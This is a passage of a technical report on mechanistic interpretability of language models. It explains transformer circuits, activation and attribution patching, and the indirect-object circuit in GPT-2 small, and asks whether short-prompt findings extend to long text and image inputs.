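# Mechanistic interpretability of language models on short prompts, and why long multimodal inputs pose different problems

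## How these models read text and images, and how researchers test their parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure those weights implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

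Most of the best-known interpretability findings about language models come from prompts of a few words to a few dozen. Users give these models contracts, photographs and video, which take up hundreds to hundreds of thousands of positions in the input. Whether the findings hold for these longer inputs depends partly on how the models work and partly on how the research methods work.

### One sentence through a transformer

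The models are transformers, networks that take in a sequence and predict what comes next. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real tokenizers often split a rare name like "Colosseum", but for simplicity this example keeps each word whole, so the prompt has four tokens, at positions 1 to 4. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and then keeps one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

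The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. The vector at any point is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added.

At the start, the vector at position 4 contains nothing but the token "in". For the model to answer "Rome", something about the Colosseum has to travel from position 2 to position 4, and only attention heads move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, a head adds the following to position $i$ (leaving out a scaling constant):

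$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j\right)$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. Each one measures how heavily position $i$ draws on position $j$, and for a given $i$ they sum to 1. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the pattern, so this half of the head is called the QK circuit. The other half, the OV circuit, is the product $W_OW_V$, which determines what the head copies once the pattern is fixed. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so one can study where a head attends without yet knowing what it copies.

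An MLP transforms each position's vector without access to any other position. It could, for example, turn "Colosseum" at position 2 into something closer to "Colosseum, in Rome" before a head reads it. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at position 4 into one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" gets the highest one if the model predicts correctly.

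### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found the induction head, the first small mechanism to come out of this way of describing transformers, in models with two layers and no MLPs. An induction head completes repetitions, so after A B ... A, it predicts B. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat".

Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. The later head is the induction head. At the second "cat", its QK circuit matches the current token against this copied information and attends to "sat", and its OV circuit then raises the logit of "sat". The rule works for any A and B, which is why Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could define induction heads by their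 behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that later tokens in an input are easier to predict than earlier ones. They compared prediction at the 500th token with prediction at the 50th, in contexts of 512 tokens, so this work was not limited to single sentences. They rate their evidence for the claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large models.

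Classic induction heads copy single tokens, but in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found a second set of heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Copying cannot solve some in-context tasks, such as an example from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", whose answer, "Cairo", is not in the prompt.

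### Replacing one part at a time

An attention pattern that looks meaningful proves little about what the output depends on. The standard causal test is activation patching. It takes two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted one), and three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the internal activations.
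2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with its saved clean value.

If the third run moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", the activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the change so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration:

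$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With invented figures, a clean value of 4, a corrupted value of −4 and a patched value of 2 give 6/8, or 0.75.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that these tests can disagree. For example, if either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who ran only that test on each head would wrongly dismiss both.

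The choice of the second prompt matters at least as much. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre cannot find a part that represents "the answer is a city", because that part behaves identically in both runs. Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. When they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, the apparent importance of the MLPs for recalling a fact peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in a similar subject instead, the peak nearly vanished. They recommend swapping, because noise may push the model into states it never enters on real text.

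Swapping requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. This is easy with four-word prompts. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) fit all prompts for a task to one template, discard those that do not fit, and keep only questions with one-word answers. They describe such constraints as standard. It is hard to see how one would do the same with two arbitrary forty-page reports.

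### Cheaper estimates, and blocked connections

Patching also costs a run of the model for every activation. GPT-2 small, the smallest model of that family, has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once from gradients. Let $z_u$ be the output of part $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ a loss, for instance the negative of the logit difference. The estimated effect of corrupting the connection from $u$ to a later part $v$ is

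$$\Delta L\approx(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_vL(s)$$

where the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. This is a first-order approximation: the size of the change times the slope at the starting point. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

A slope at one point can mislead. If the loss happens to be flat there, the estimate is zero even when the full replacement would change the answer. The version with integrated gradients averages the slope at $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' input vectors, $z'$ and $z$:

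$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_vL\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough for the correction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that, without this correction, the estimates correlate only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2=0.27$) and are about twice as large as the true effects, although the method still recovers most of the components that researchers had found by hand.

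Attention knockout is a narrower test of whether the output needs information to pass directly between certain positions. The researcher chooses a range of layers and sets the attention scores from position 4 to position 2, for example, to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. If the model still predicts "Rome", it did not need that direct route in those layers, though the information may still have passed through position 3.

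### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that, so the claim goes, carries out a particular task. To test the claim, researchers keep the circuit running on the clean prompt and replace everything outside it, usually with activations from the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues score the result as

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's performance on clean inputs, $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones, and $m$ the performance with only the circuit intact (this $m$ has nothing to do with the number of points above). A score near 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the connections that recover at least 85% of performance; Nikankin and colleagues accept anything above 80%.

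A high faithfulness score shows that a set of parts suffices on the tested prompts, but calling it *the* mechanism for the task takes further evidence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. Within a task, the same parts recurred from example to example. But under the integrated-gradients method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's. Circuits that this method found for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits that it and a second method found for the same task (0.23). Circuits of single MLP neurons were specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recurred across examples.

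### Features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. Many researchers therefore describe activations in terms of features, which are directions in the vector space that each ideally stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. This gives a readable account of what the model represents at one point, but it does not cleanly show how one feature causes another. To trace those effects across layers, researchers can replace an MLP with a transcoder, which learns to imitate the MLP's input-output behaviour through features. Both methods are approximations, and Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, include what their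 transcoders fail to reproduce as a separate error term.

### How an image enters

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. The common design has an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Google's open Gemma 3 family is an example.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder of about 400 million parameters that accepts square images of 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then maps the remaining 256 vectors to the width of the residual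 stream, and the model inserts them among the text tokens. Google's *Gemma explained* calls the component that produces these 256 vectors the MultiModalProjector.

Each image token thus nominally covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder is a transformer and mixes information across the whole picture before the averaging. An image token also has no entry in the vocabulary, so researchers can't read it directly as they can a text token such as "Colosseum". Inside the language model, Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, whereas text tokens attend only backwards.

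The number 256 is a design choice. The models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) allow a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model.

### Length, and three things that are easily mistaken for it

In this report, a "short" input has tens of tokens, about a sentence or a small paragraph, and a "long" input has thousands or more. An input with one image falls in between, with hundreds of tokens. At Gemma 3's rate of 256 tokens per image, twenty video frames come to 5,120 tokens, and the larger Gemma 3 models accept up to 128,000.

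Testing a model's parts can take far more runs on longer inputs. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so patching the residual stream once at every layer and position takes 340 runs for a ten-token prompt, 8,704 for the tokens of one image and more than four million for a full context. Short prompts also leave some behaviour untested. Five out of six layers in Gemma 3 attend only within a window of 1,024 tokens. This limit has no effect on a thirty-token prompt, so experiments on such prompts cannot show what it does.

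Four variables separate the classic experiments from everyday use: input length, the number of items the model has to keep apart, modality (text or image), and model size. A single sentence that assigns ten hats to ten people has more items to keep apart than a long essay about one person. The variables tend to change together. For example, Nikankin and colleagues give models the sum "56 + 14" either as text or as a picture of the same characters. In Gemma 3, switching from text to the picture also lengthens the input from a handful of tokens to 256.

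Benchmarks also combine long inputs with multiple target items. Google DeepMind reports that on a retrieval test with eight target items in 128,000 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 13.5 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4. The scores do not show whether the length or the number of items caused Gemma 3's low score. Model size alone does not explain the gap, since the smallest Gemma 4, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, scored 19.1.

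This matters in practice to anyone who wants to rely on interpretability in deployed systems, for instance to monitor them. Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts on which the researcher ran it. Olsson and colleagues add that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate after a long context, because the context changes what the model does. A mechanism established on "The Colosseum is in" may also operate when the model is halfway through a long report with photographs, but researchers would need to test that separately.

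## A circuit for one kind of sentence in GPT-2 small

Before 2022, researchers had mostly explained simple behaviours of small models in detail, or complicated behaviours of larger models in outline. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted something in between, a detailed account of how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of ordinary English sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the resulting circuit the most studied in any language model. Because so many researchers have re-examined it with altered sentences and tests, it is an unusually good example of how much a circuit analysis depends on its prompts.

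### The sentence and its template

The task is indirect object identification, which means naming the person who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right name for every such sentence: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates of this type. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template comes in two versions, with the answer either first or second in the opening pair. Every inserted word is one token long, so all prompts from one version of a template have the same length, and the second "John" always falls at the same position.

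Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. This comparison leaves out every other word in the vocabulary. The right name's probability averaged 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports that the model gets 79.7% of prompts right. This figure is presumably lower than 99.3% because the right name had to rank above all other words.

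Patching also needs comparison prompts, which Wang and colleagues made by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Grammatically, the next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice, so the rule no longer determines which one.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later part that reads it. A large effect then shows that the head matters, but leaves open which later part made use of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to answer that second question. It changes what one head (the sender) contributes to one chosen destination (the receiver):

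1. Run the original prompt and the three-name prompt, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its saved original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

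Step 2 holds all the other heads fixed, so the change cannot reach the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

They started at the end, with the final residual stream at the last position as the receiver. Three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. These became the name mover heads. The next round took their queries as the receiver and found four more heads, and so on back towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, they do the following, roughly in order of layer:

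| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
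| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | takes over if the name movers fail |

The evidence for the name movers is the strongest. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and then through the unembedding. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers suppress the name they attend to just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions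 less confident, which would reduce the training loss when a prediction is wrong.

The induction heads would usually attend to "went" and raise the probability that "went" comes next. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A head's usual function is therefore not enough to predict its function in a given task.

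What the S-inhibition heads pass on has two parts. One part identifies the name to avoid, and the other identifies the position to avoid, whatever name stands there. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from prompts with other names, or with the opening names swapped. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,P+0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted. $T$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for an inverted signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

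Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of length by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns". The logit difference barely moved, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the position signal doesn't depend on how far the names are from the start of the input. They expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) later revised this reading in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They decomposed the attention layers' outputs into features and found that the signal depended on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so a researcher using only the original dataset could easily mistake one signal for the other.

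### Three tests of the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. This method, called mean ablation, removes information that varies among those prompts, such as the specific names, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. They computed the averages separately for each template because the same position holds a verb in one template and a noun in another.

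Their faithfulness test compares the logit difference of the isolated circuit with that of the full model. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's. (Unlike in the formula from Hanna and colleagues, this percentage is calculated without subtracting the performance on corrupted prompts.) The MLPs were left running during the test. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads describe how information moves between positions but leave out part of the computation.

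A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues had reason to worry about completeness, because when they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Backup heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, made the model robust to such losses. To test completeness, they removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did so for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap between them of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret these sets.

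A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. Each of the 26 heads passed this test in at least one situation, where removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though that is a low threshold for some of them.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to evaluate a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the 26-head version, coming within 0.1 of the full model. But the smaller circuit is easier to prove incomplete, because it leaves out the heads that take over when others fail.

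### When both names occur twice

The rule "discard the repeated name" gives no answer if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

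They left open how the circuit itself behaves on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up that question. They inserted "Mary was happy." before the last clause, and in a second variant also "Mary sat on a bench." They then ran the original circuit and the full model on 200 prompts of each kind:

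| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance dropped, but the circuit's hardly did. A circuit that outperforms the model is a poor explanation of it. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way the circuit was tested. Isolating the circuit means cutting every path that isn't part of it. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads receive direct input only from the second "John", since no other token had mattered on the original prompts. With the other paths cut, these heads never receive the information that "Mary" is also repeated, which reveals the correct answer to the circuit. In the full model, for example, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides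 its attention about evenly between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads each time. They count 110 connections in the original circuit. The two new circuits add 10 and 20 more, which carry the repeats of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. These circuits reach 76.5% and 77.8% of the model's performance, slightly under the 80% that Nikankin and colleagues accept, so some of the behaviour remains unexplained. Both the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came first in the prompt, apparently because head 2.2 attends mostly to the word after whichever name appears first.

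The model used the same heads on the new prompts, but the published three-step rule failed to predict what the model would do on them. The longer variant adds only two short sentences and two mentions of a name, so it is better evidence about repeated names than about long inputs.

### How the score depends on the test

Unlike Nainani and colleagues, who changed the prompts, Miller and colleagues kept the prompts and changed how they removed everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole head outputs, used averages as replacements, and treated each head as part of the circuit only at its specified positions. The alternatives are to replace individual connections, take replacement values from a single other prompt, or count a head as included or excluded everywhere. Across combinations of these choices, the same circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, compared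 with the original 87%. The variant that best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, which replaces individual connections at the specified positions, gave a median well over 100%.

The circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 525%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so although the circuit matches the model on average, it differs from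 the model on many individual sentences.

Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. If a researcher replaces activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever establishes that a name should come next. Replacements taken from three-name prompts already carry that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Miller and colleagues show the same effect for information about position, using tiny transformers compiled from a known program. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in all prompts of equal length, so swapping activations between such prompts doesn't change what the connection carries, and a search can leave it out. Setting the connection to zero, however, breaks the program. Once they matched the reference circuit to the method of removal, all three automatic search methods they tried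 recovered it perfectly. For a model that reads inputs of varying length, information about position does vary, and a circuit derived from uniform prompts may lack the parts that handle it.

### What the template provides

Nearly every step so far relies on a given position, such as position 10, meaning the same thing across prompts. Researchers need this consistency to average activations "at the second John", patch from one prompt into the matching place in another, or state that a head acts at the last position. The 15 templates do not line up word for word, so Wang and colleagues matched positions using five roles that they could name by hand and that occur in every template: the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject, the word after the first mention, and the final token.

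Automatic methods for finding circuits usually ignore position. They score each connection at every position, add up the scores, and include the connection everywhere or nowhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors this causes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a connection scores +100 at the second "John" and −95 at the final "to". The sum is only 5, so the search discards the connection even though it matters a great deal at both positions. The opposite error occurs when a connection scores 10 at each of fifteen positions. Its total of 150 ranks it above a connection that scores 100 at a single position, although its effect at any one position is small. Over 300 positions, a score of 1 at each would outrank the 100, so this second error should get worse as inputs grow.

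Both errors occur on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between repeats of the same ranking on different subsets of the data. For overestimation, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

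Their remedy scores each connection separately at each position. The usual attribution patching formula works only if the sending and receiving parts are at the same position, and attention connects different ones. For a head $h$ at position $t$, they therefore swap in one corrupted query, key or value at a time, recompute that head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient:

$$\Delta M\approx\left(z^{*}_{h,t}-z_{h,t}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{z_{h,t}}M$$

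$M$ is the performance measure, $z_{h,t}$ is the head's normal output, and $z^{*}_{h,t}$ is its output after the swap. For example, if the swap replaces the key or value at position 5, the formula estimates how much the head's output at position 15 depended on position 5.

### Spans in place of fixed positions

Scores for single positions raise the alignment problem again. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1453 to 14" have the same structure, but everything after the subject is shifted. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that together cover each prompt from start to end. "War" and "Black Plague" both fall into a span called "subject". The method scores the connections in each actual prompt, adds up those that link the same two spans, and averages over the dataset $D$:

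$$g_S(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)}g_x(e')$$

Here $e$ is a connection between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to it. The search builds a circuit from span-level connections. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate it back into token-level connections.

They also automated the writing of schemas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, received three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group, and then merged the three into one. If it couldn't apply the merged schema to at least 80% of those prompts, the process started again. In a second version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the answer, according to their gradients. The mask helped, for example, on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. Both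 the human schema and the masked version split "1741" into "17" and "41", a distinction the task depends on, while Claude without the mask put all four digits into one span.

Haklay and colleagues compared the methods on that task, the indirect-object task and a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, using GPT-2 small and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Circuits that distinguish positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't. For the year task, the researchers report similar faithfulness with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". Schemas written with the mask did about as well as human ones. But the pipeline was somewhat erratic. In three runs of one condition, Claude could validly apply its schema to 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts. The main results come from the best run in each case.

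Variable length is therefore manageable as long as the order of the parts stays fixed. But the order varies even within the indirect-object task. "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" put the answer and the subject in opposite orders, so Haklay and colleagues treated them as separate datasets, each with its own schema.

It is less clear what a schema would look like for free text. Standard contracts might share a sequence such as parties, term, payment and signatures, but two news reports about the same flood share only a topic and perhaps a headline. One could use very broad spans, such as "background", but positive and negative scores within a 200-token span could cancel again, because the formula adds them up. The spans also have to reflect how the model processes the text, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

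Images have the opposite problem. In Gemma 3, every picture fills the same 16 by 16 grid, so position 40 always refers to the same region, but that region may show a dog in one picture and sky in the next. Labelling tokens by object would give them a common role across pictures, but a span has to be continuous, and a dog's tokens are usually spread over several rows with background in between. The dog may also come before the ball in one picture and after it in another. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by fitting image prompts to a fixed layout, but then the pictures they study are as uniform as the sentences above.

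### The cost of more positions

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 parts. Patching each part once at each position takes 2,340 runs for a 15-token prompt. A 300-token prompt, which is about the length of one Gemma 3 image with a short question, takes 46,800 runs, or 20 times as many, and each run processes a longer input.

Connections between positions grow faster in number. If each position pairs with itself and with every earlier one, 15 positions form 120 pairs and 300 positions form 45,150. Haklay and colleagues count on average about 593,000 connections for GPT-2 small on one version of the indirect-object prompts, compared with 32,491 when positions are ignored. Their graph repeats those 32,491 at every position and adds three per head (query, key and value) for every pair of positions. By the same rule, 300 positions give about 29 million connections. Two thirds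 of these run between positions, compared with about a tenth at 15 positions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the count is 25.7 million even on the short prompts.

Attribution patching avoids the need to patch 29 million connections one at a time, which would be impractical. The position-aware version must recompute a head's output for each replaced query, key or value, so part of its computation still grows with the number of pairs, but each step involves one head instead of the whole model.

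Haklay and colleagues use the plain single-slope estimate, which tracks true patching effects only loosely. Because the slope is measured on the intact model, it is unlikely to reliably predict the effects of heads such as the backup name movers, which matter mainly after other heads have been removed. Researchers can at least check the finished circuit with real ablations, as Haklay and colleagues do, because this takes one run per prompt instead of one per connection. The check shows whether the selected connections suffice on those prompts, but it can easily miss a redundant route that the estimates had scored near zero.

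### Larger models on the same short sentences

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but model size and input length are separate problems. In a preliminary look at the next model up, GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that, as in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the output. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, varied size much further while keeping prompts to about a sentence. The preprint compares three models from the Pythia family with three from Qwen2.5, a newer family, on indirect objects, induction and simple facts. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, most damaging first, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% damage:

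| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task even before any removals, so its entry for that task means little. The entry of 1 for facts in the smallest Qwen model is also doubtful, because the preprint's text gives eight removals.

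Within each family, the number of removals needed doesn't rise with model size for indirect objects, and for facts Pythia's middle model needs the fewest. This is not what we would expect if larger models simply spread their work over more heads. The gap between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia does not. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

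The effect of a single removal is also hard to interpret. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer, and a head that early may do something that nearly all text requires. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, does not rule that out. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small were an attempt to explain how a behaviour works. The counts measure how easily it breaks, so a model that fails after one removal may still need a long explanation.

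## Attribution graphs for prompts of tens of words

The circuit in GPT-2 small consists of whole attention heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks the MLPs down into features, takes the attention patterns as given, and explains one prompt at a time. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on that prompt influence each other and the next token. The method doesn't need a second prompt that matches the first token for token, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text.

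Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later replicated and extended the work.

### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

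$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix measures how strongly each feature is present. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so only a few features stay active. The decoder matrices then add up the contributions from this layer's features and those of all earlier layers. Training minimises

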